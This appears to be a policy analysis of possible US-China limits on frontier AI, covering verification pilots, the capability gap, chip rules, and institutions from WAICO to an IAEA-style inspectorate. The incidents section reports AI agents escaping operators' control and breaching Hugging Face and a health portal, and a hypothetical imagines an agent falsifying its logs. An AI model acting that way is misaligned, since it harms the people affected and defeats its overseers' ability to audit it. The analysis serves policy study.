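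Choussat and Khoja say that inspectors inside a company could see which tasks a model was practicing and how much computing power its agents used. Such inspections would probably work at declared laboratories, but only with the most revealing kind of access. The alternative is equipment that confirms a narrow claim, such as that a site is running only one approved model. It would reveal much less, but nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a government's attempts to defeat it.

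### A test of hiding and seeking

Engineers have begun to build prototypes of verification systems. Amodo, a hardware company with a commercial interest in verification, is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing its monitoring on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the failures as well as the successes. A rack is far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips, and neither project includes Chinese engineers. The think tank IFP has recommended building a fully verifiable data center in the United States.

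A convincing pilot would have to measure both sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. At a working data center with several thousand chips, one team would try to run forbidden training, including reinforcement learning disguised as customer service. A second team would try to detect it with the agreed equipment, while a third would use the same data to learn whatever secrets it could about the model and the site. The exercise would show how long detection took and which secrets leaked. American and Chinese specialists could then repeat it together at a site with nothing valuable to steal, much as American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear tests in 1988.

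Each government could test on its own whether hidden sites can be found. One agency would hide 10,000 chips somewhere in the country, and another would search for them using only what a foreign power could obtain. This would require no trust between the rivals and reveal nothing to the other side, although each government would need a competent body to run the test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has clearly given any institution the job of evaluating advanced AI. The two countries planned in November to discuss sharing test methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), so a joint pilot would at least fit their existing agenda.

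If the monitors caught disguised training within days and the third team learned nothing useful, governments could no longer refuse inspection of declared sites on technical grounds. If the searchers took two years to find the 10,000 chips, a cap of 10^27 operations would fail at the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, because the secret run could already have finished.

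## Whether the capability gap, domestic politics and accidents favour agreement

Good inspection helps only governments that already want a limit. Sears thought they were most likely to want one when the balance of power was stable, when influential people at home did not profit from rivalry, and when leaders feared the shared danger more than each other. In late 2026 the balance was unsettled. Many of the people building AI in the United States wanted to slow down, but neither president spoke as if AI worried him more than the other country did.

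### How far behind China is

Analysts measure the gap in months or in test scores, and the two measures give very different impressions. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimate how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute makes similar estimates, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. Stanford University and Bloomberg Intelligence compare test scores, as Business Today (2026) and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describe.

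| Who measured | Period | How far China was behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May |

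The percentages probably make the race look closer than it is, because scores bunch together on a test that most leading models do well on. On the test Bloomberg used, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. On a broader index, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American model 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

Even the estimates in months differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The British institute found China catching up, while CAISI found it falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap and that CAISI, as a US government body, may have its own political agenda. By late November, Tom's Hardware put the gap at up to nine months. Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent chips abroad, and American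 companies had made *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a better one) more difficult. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

These comparisons cover only released models, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how the unreleased ones compare. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

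Politicians choose the figures that suit them. Trump said in August that the United States was ahead "by a lot" (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). Two months earlier, his former AI adviser David Sacks had put the lead at six to nine months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported that the gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

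The difference in computing power is much larger and less disputed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. It projects that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggled chips may have made up a third of China's total by the end of 2025. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the Americans with a small fraction of their hardware, but they are vulnerable if Washington closes the remaining gaps in its export controls.

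### The chip rule of November 2026

On November 16 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires suppliers and foreign data centers to get an American license before they use controlled chips to give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed. About 760 Nvidia H100s would reach that figure. The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

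Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that rented chips could have supplied a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If officials enforce the rule on remote access, it will therefore hurt China more than another limit on direct sales would. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told an interviewer that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy with a license, and that China's own chips were "probably many years behind."

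The rule on remote access to advanced AI chips was due to take effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce issued the rule but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, a sign of disagreement inside the government. Bessent's Treasury was tightening chip controls while he led the AI talks with Beijing, yet Xi still went ahead with the meeting. Pressure over chips evidently does not prevent agreements that require few concessions, though it may make Beijing less willing to consider a limit that would preserve its disadvantage.

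### Would a lead or parity help more?

The argument for a clear lead is that it lets the leader be careful. Amodei argues that stricter export controls would preserve the American advantage and give companies room to develop their models more cautiously, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An American slowdown might also narrow the lead less than one would expect, because Chinese companies that rely on distillation would have fewer new models to copy.

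Trump draws the opposite conclusion, and his attitude is roughly that of the United States in 1946. He told reporters the day after Xi's September visit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

A close rival has mostly served as an argument for speed, although some think a narrow lead favours agreement because neither side can be sure of winning and the leader knows its bargaining power may not last. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Sacks said the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reports. Trump has also cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom. He has therefore used both a large lead and a threatened one as reasons to keep going, so a change in the gap alone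 seems unlikely to change his mind.

Parity would make equal concessions easier to design, and the superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces when they limited missile defenses in 1972. But parity would also make a limit on AI harder to police, because evenly matched rivals have less time to detect cheating in Gan's model. The situation in late 2026 may be worse for agreement than either parity or a secure lead, since McGuire argued that neither country has much interest in a freeze while China believes it can catch up.

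Sears thought a settled ranking mattered more than the size of the lead. If the ranking were settling, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap would stay near its average for a couple of years, and officials in both countries would begin to agree about who was ahead. Since 2023, the estimate has ranged from 4 to 14 months. A jump in Chinese chip production, or a sudden American advance from AI systems that help build their successors, would show that the balance was becoming less stable.

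### American companies, politicians and voters

Sears worried that scientists who warned of catastrophe would have few sources of influence besides their expertise. In 2026, employees and heads of the companies building AI were among those giving the warnings.

In late July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that the signers wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Limiting the request in this way made the letter easier to sign, and it gives a government something useful to do before it has decided on a limit. Axios' *AI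 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem in the same terms as the rivalry between states, with no laboratory able to risk slowing down alone.

Amodei went further on November 30. He proposed a law with five elements:

- risk assessments that also cover the training and use of models inside a company
- mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders
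- independent evaluators with the same sort of access as employees
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve future ones
- government power to block a model if its abilities outrun its safeguards

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the CEO still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and plans to test a 14-day wait of its own.

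These delays are large compared with the American lead. If China did not slow down, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up 28 to 42 percent of a seven-month advantage, and each new generation of models would bring another wait. The real loss would be smaller, because a company could do other research in the meantime. But the possible loss explains why Amodei combines caution at home with tighter controls on China.

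On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Under the proposal, laboratories would move each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Two governments could in principle check this score on sealed equipment without exchanging models. However, OpenAI's figures are for base models, and later training can make a model much more capable without improving its base score.

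Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The *Global Times* had made much the same complaint about Amodei's September proposal. The complaint has some merit, since large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, and chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But a compulsory wait would hurt the leading companies most, because they would be holding back the strongest models.

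Others think the companies are offering too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently outlaw AI that is "superintelligent" in the older sense of the word. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to do the same, even as it pushes them to adopt better safety practices.

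Financial interests mostly favor continuing AI development without a limit. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit on its next models could reduce what investors will pay. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so for now a limit would cost American business more than Chinese business. But not every company gains from rivalry with China. Nvidia, for example, has argued for selling more chips there.

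In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults favored rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development, while 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Given these views, a president could sign a mutual limit on AI, but voters would punish one who seemed to let the country fall behind.

The clearest sign of domestic change would be a law that slowed the leading American companies regardless of what China did, but Congress has not passed one. The US government has held back an OpenAI model, but it did so for national security, and a government can do that without wanting an agreement with its rival.

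### What Chinese companies, scientists and officials want

There is less evidence from China because companies and scientists there have less freedom to campaign in public. The companies' commercial motives are mixed. With more than 1,100 language models on the market and prices falling, Chinese AI may stay unprofitable until 2030, according to a Bloomberg analyst quoted in Mint. Some companies might welcome a rule that let everyone spend less. But CAISI reports that Z.ai, one of the leading developers, had a stock market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, after revenue of only $105 million the year before. Its investors are paying for future growth that a freeze could prevent.

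Chinese laboratories' most visible political worry is access to markets. According to Singh, developers fear that Washington will restrict their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and senior scientists such as Andrew Yao have joined Western colleagues in warning about loss of control. There appears to be no Chinese counterpart to *Pacing the Frontier*, but this is weak evidence of what engineers there believe.

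Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He said they want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, though the military and security services want it too. If he is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington assumes by accepting a cap on only the largest training runs.

Trump gives a different impression. After the Beijing summit in May, he said Xi had told him that "the two countries are fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). Trump's paraphrase of a private conversation is weak evidence of Xi's aims. Better evidence would be Beijing holding back a Chinese laboratory's strongest model because it might escape control, rather than because of its political output.

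### Leaders' beliefs and the lesson of Cuba

Trump does not sound frightened of AI. In the same September remarks, he compared the fears to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign, both of which he calls hoaxes. His tone changed slightly at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, where, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required care. Xi, speaking in Shanghai in July, warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices." The danger he described was being left out, which is a reason to build more AI.

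People who hope that leaders will change their minds often cite the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war before Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Coded messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, so Khrushchev broadcast his final reply over Moscow radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

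The best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis mattered is that Khrushchev rejected this kind of partial test ban in August 1962 and accepted it less than a year later, though neither country had changed its leader. Kennedy reportedly thought afterwards that the chance of war had been between one in three and one in two.

But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public for even longer. Officials and strategists had discussed a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington.

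The treaty also banned less than its supporters had wanted. The Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year to check a complete ban, while the Americans wanted seven. The two sides avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests legal, and both continued them for more than 25 years. After the crisis, the Soviet Union built many more missiles so it would never again have to back down from a weaker position.

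The crisis probably brought forward some agreements that required little sacrifice and whose terms were largely ready. A similar effect would still be useful for AI, and it is a good reason to prepare tools and draft rules before a crisis, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked. But the crisis is much weaker evidence that fear alone would end a race. The clearest sign that a leader's beliefs had changed would be a sacrifice, such as a president delaying a valuable military AI system because it might escape control. A speech about shared responsibility would be weaker evidence because it requires none.

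### The AI agent incidents of 2026

No AI event has frightened leaders as the Cuban missile crisis did, but several incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents could escape their operators' control. In the largest, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

The industry reacted quickly. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) links the July letter to the incident. Amodei said two developments had hardened his position: the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)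 reports that the company's documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, and that the growth sped up after the company responded to the incident.

It is harder to show that the incidents moved the two governments to act. The US-China incident channel followed two months later, but Trump and Xi had already discussed AI safeguards in May. The known victims were in the United States and Australia, so China had suffered no known harm that would explain its agreement. Trump also dismissed fears about AI the day after the summit that produced the channel. The incidents probably gave negotiators a concrete subject for existing talks. A draft plan for the channel from before July would confirm this, while records of officials asking for a channel because of the Hugging Face incident would count against it.

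### Would a worse accident bring rivals together?

Accidents have led rival powers both to cooperate and to blame each other. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By September, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a convention that required members to report reactor accidents that might affect other countries. Nobody doubted where the radiation came from, and a duty to report civilian accidents did not threaten either side's weapons.

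COVID-19 did far more damage but had the opposite effect on US-China relations. Trump called it the "Chinese virus," while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. Scientists still disagree about how the pandemic began, so each government could keep giving the explanation that suited it.

An AI accident would probably be more like COVID-19 in this respect. Suppose an agent shuts down hospitals in Shanghai. It could be running on an American model, on servers in a third country, for a customer nobody can identify. Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, which would be harder if the agent had falsified its logs.

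Washington could just as easily blame China for an accident. Bessent already describes Chinese models as "dangerous" and says that attackers are using them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American systems at hacking but that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. After a serious accident involving a Chinese open-weight model, Washington might tighten chip controls again.

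An accident that hurt only the country responsible would avoid this quarrel, but it might not help much. After an American disaster, Americans could demand strict rules while Beijing saw a chance to catch up. As the earlier worked example showed, alarm in only one government is not enough for mutual restraint. The accident could even make agreement less likely by showing generals how powerful the technology was, as Hiroshima did for Stalin.

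An accident would be most likely to produce a Chernobyl-like response if it harmed both countries, had a cause that both could establish, and suggested a remedy cheap enough to adopt quickly. Observers could tell within days whether it was leading towards cooperation. It might bring the rivals closer if the responsible government handed over technical records and the other called the event a malfunction. It would more likely speed up the race if the records stayed secret and officials began talking about an attack.

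## Which shared institutions rivals would join

In December 2026, no international body that included both the United States and China had any power to limit AI. The newest AI organization is based in Shanghai and does not include the United States, which also voted against the scientific panel that the United Nations appointed.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organization, along with a Chinese plan for governing AI, at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organization of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation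 on AI for the benefit of all humanity.

The organization's main functions are more modest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical standards, making countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. None of these would stop a member from building anything. Xinhua reported after the signing that membership would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development and would not affect its cooperation with non-members. A Kazakh government notice reproduced by Mail.ru adds that the organization deals only with civilian AI.

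WAICO has a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. It tries to reach consensus first and otherwise needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of them could then pass a decision over China's objection. China therefore has no veto, but it will rarely need one because it hosts the organization and provides most of the benefits. It is unclear how much China will pay. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, found that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work.

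The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories. India's World reports that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was a founder, and that nobody expected one to join.

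China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement and Russia's acceptance of it both took effect on November 26. That date may apply to Russia alone, since China had ratified only twenty days earlier. WAICO therefore has members and rules, but as an AI authority it is still at the first level, a place for governments to talk.

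### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has two newer AI bodies that every country can influence. The General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and both exclude military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings and compare their rules.

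The panel belongs to the second level, shared assessment. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel promised to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. But its experts work mainly from published research and have no right to examine a company's unreleased models, so they cannot tell either government what the other's laboratories have built.

In February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted for the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat told the General Assembly that the panel was an overreach and that governing AI was not a matter for the UN to dictate. The US position on the Dialogue follows from a September 2025 statement to the Security Council, in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI."

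The two governments were much closer in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills that July. Neither resolution was binding. A new president explains the later American reversal better than the balance of power between the two countries, which changed too little in the next two years to account for it.

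China's support for the UN also serves its own interests. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries there share Beijing's dislike of American technology controls. A panel that can only summarize research also will not slow the work of Chinese laboratories.

### Is WAICO a shared authority or a means of competing?

Supporters can point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At the conference the next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xiong's *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (2026) says that rich countries worry about how to control the most advanced systems, while most of WAICO's founders first want the means to build and run any system at all. AI Central's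 *China Plants The Flag* cites some evidence for this from a June 2026 study comparing WAICO with fifteen other bodies that deal with AI. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies had put development at the center of its work.

Others see a contest for customers and influence. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* calls the organization a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute contrasted an open path led by Beijing through WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive blocs. Common standards and open-source software would also help Chinese companies, whose models anyone can download, win markets that American companies serve through paid subscriptions.

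Russia's stated reasons for joining fit both readings. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that membership would strengthen the global dialogue on technology and help promote Russian products abroad. Russia has few advanced chips and no part in the US-China incident channel, so a founding seat in Shanghai gives it a standing in AI diplomacy that it would not get from the work of its laboratories.

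Poorer members have practical reasons to join. Kazakhstan's notice lists narrowing the technology gap as a reason to sign. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 members even if nobody else received any. CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly looks like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. A government that expects little from WAICO still has reason to join, because membership costs it almost nothing and may get it better terms from American suppliers.

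Washington may make it harder for countries to belong to both the US and Chinese camps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that in August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both.

The competitive reading fits WAICO's first months better, since its members have agreed to share technology but not to limit anything. That could change if the Council adopted a safety standard that held back a leading Chinese company and Beijing enforced it, because WAICO would then have restrained the only AI power among its members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that the Council may grant observer status, which would let American officials attend without their country joining.

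The United States has so far stayed out of an organization that imposes no limits and opposed a UN panel with no power to inspect. The US-China agreements are well explained by how little they required either country to give up, but that cannot explain these refusals. One possible reason is fear of helping China to lead, which would support Sears. But the Trump administration also announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international organizations, many of which had nothing to do with China, so its objection to the UN panel probably owes at least as much to a general dislike of such bodies. Trump may still sign an agreement with Xi despite that dislike.

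### An inspectorate modeled on the IAEA

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether the project met safety standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the next month that he was open to the idea. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI did not yet recommend such an agency, but thought governments might need a body with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

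At the IAEA, a board of 35 countries decides whether a state has broken its commitments. It can report a violation to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the Council can impose sanctions. An AI agency could work the same way and offer members access to chips or advanced models.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for an AI agency on the most important point, because it exempts the leading powers from inspection and an AI agency would have to inspect them. The United States, China and Russia could also each veto any Security Council resolution against their own country. The agency could still warn everyone that one of them had cheated, but the response would have to come from a rival, which might cut off the cheater's chip supply or resume its own training.

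International staff would not remove the fear of spying either. American intelligence agencies used the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to collect information for themselves. China would remember that, and it has far fewer allies than the United States among the countries that could supply experts in advanced AI.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder version in 2023. An international body would certify each country's regulator instead of inspecting its companies, and members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or sell chips to them. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the laboratories and could work well for countries that want to trade with each other. Between the United States and China, it would depend on each trusting the other's regulator to report violations by companies that the regulator's own government wanted to win.

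An agency could also start work before any treaty set limits. The five recognized nuclear powers have all let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants of their own choosing, and China's arrangement dates from 1989. Washington and Beijing could each choose one data center for inspection in the same way. These inspections would prove nothing about other sites, but they would help the agency build a staff, develop methods and establish a record of keeping secrets.

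### A laboratory modeled on CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 so countries could share machines none of them could easily afford alone. Each member state has one vote on its council and contributes according to its national income. The laboratory does no military work and publishes its results.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want only a large public research center, perhaps for safety. Such a center would not restrict anyone's AI development. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stronger institution, a Multinational AGI Consortium that alone could develop the most advanced AI. Member governments would run it together, ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This is the fifth level of AI authority, and it resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

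An exclusive joint laboratory would remove the race between its members, since they would all own whatever it discovered. They would also expose nearly everything to each other, because American and Chinese engineers would work on the same code and could take home what they had learned if the project collapsed. Inspectors would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere. One country would also have to host the finished system, but a small neutral country could not defend it, and neither rival would want it on the other's territory.

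CERN is a weak precedent because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever became a member, and particle physics had little military value by the time it opened. CERN also ended most cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a better precedent. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. Gorbachev suggested a joint fusion project to Reagan at their 1985 summit. Governments signed the ITER agreement 21 years later, and the project is scheduled to start research operations in 2034. The members share the intellectual property, and each builds parts of the machine. Rivals could accept this because nobody expected fusion to give anyone an advantage soon. Leaders who believe AI will give someone an advantage within a few years would have much more reason to keep their best work to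 themselves.

### Agreements that start with two powers

Under a US-China agreement, the two governments would make all the decisions, and other countries could join later. The agreement might cap training runs, ban fully autonomous AI research, or start with a promise to report accidents. Choussat and Khoja's plan, in which each country would place inspectors in the other's laboratories, would need only the two governments to sign.

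The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how two rivals might handle suspected cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow there. The Soviet Union called it a space-tracking station, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. A six-year delay was tolerable because one radar did not change the nuclear balance, but a commission on AI might have only months to resolve a suspected violation.

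Other countries would gain from a slower race, but they would have no vote on the rules and might suspect the two powers of keeping the best systems for themselves. The two powers would eventually have to offer these countries something in return, such as access to approved models.

MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 also begins with a coalition led by the United States and China, but is meant to cover the world. It aims to prevent superintelligence, in the older sense of the word, until someone can build it safely. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check. The research ban is much more intrusive, because officials would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. A technical body under the member governments would track chips and monitor their use. Members could keep using today's AI and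 would no longer have to fear that a rival was about to overtake them.

Under the draft treaty, countries would first respond to a serious breach with pressure such as trade restrictions. If a country still came close to building superintelligence, the others could sabotage its project or, as a last resort, use force. That threat would be credible if Washington and Beijing made it together against a smaller country, but if they made it against each other, it would have the same weaknesses as mutual sabotage without a treaty. Its drafters acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty.

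The ratings below assume that each proposal works as its supporters intend.

| Institution | Level of AI authority | Sovereignty given up | Secrets exposed | What members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | First | Almost none | Few | That China will share what it promised |
| UN panel and Dialogue | First and second | None | None beyond published research | That the experts are impartial |
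| IAEA-style inspectorate | Fourth, once a treaty sets limits | Control over access to large data centers | Many at declared sites, fewer with sealed equipment | That inspectors do not spy, and that someone will act on their findings |
| Exclusive CERN-style laboratory | Fifth | The right to build advanced AI alone | Nearly all | That no member takes the knowledge home or seizes the laboratory |
| US-China agreement | First to fourth, depending on its terms | Whatever the two agree to limit | Few to many, but only to one rival | That the rival has no large hidden program |
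| MIRI's draft treaty | Fourth | Large training runs, some research, free use of AI chips | Many | That detection comes early enough, and that the powers will enforce it against each other |

The exclusive laboratory would end the race most completely, but its members would have to trust one another before they had ever worked together. An inspectorate would require less trust at the start and could grow. It is the more realistic option for two governments that have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

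### Two powers first, or all states from the start?

Two governments can agree on a text that 193 would dilute or block. UN members called for a scientific panel on AI in September 2024 and received its first report 22 months later, in July 2026, even though the panel places no limits on anyone. A worse danger is that a treaty may never take effect. Negotiators finished the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. A universal AI treaty with such a rule would give every country on the list a veto.

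Talks between two powers can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the accompanying limits on offensive missiles. But the United States and China would at least be bargaining over systems they own. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the two countries.

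The remaining 18 percent is too large to ignore. Researchers have counted 20.2 million leading AI chips. If other countries hold the same share of these, they have around 3.6 million, far more than a training run of 10^27 operations needs. American companies design most of these chips, so Washington could allow sales only to countries that accept the limits. It would also need cooperation from the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and from Japan and South Korea, which supply other essential parts.

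Taiwan's chip factories are a harder problem, because China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. Taiwan could not sign a UN treaty in its own name, and China would object to any two-power agreement that treated it as a separate party. The IAEA offers a precedent for working around this. Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States.

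Legitimacy matters for practical reasons as well as for fairness. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as a privilege for the countries that had tested nuclear weapons first, and it built its own weapons. Countries that had no part in an AI agreement could host companies that wanted to avoid its rules. If two states wrote all the rules, it would also be hard to answer Hobson and Corry's fear that powerful states would pass off their interests as humanity's.

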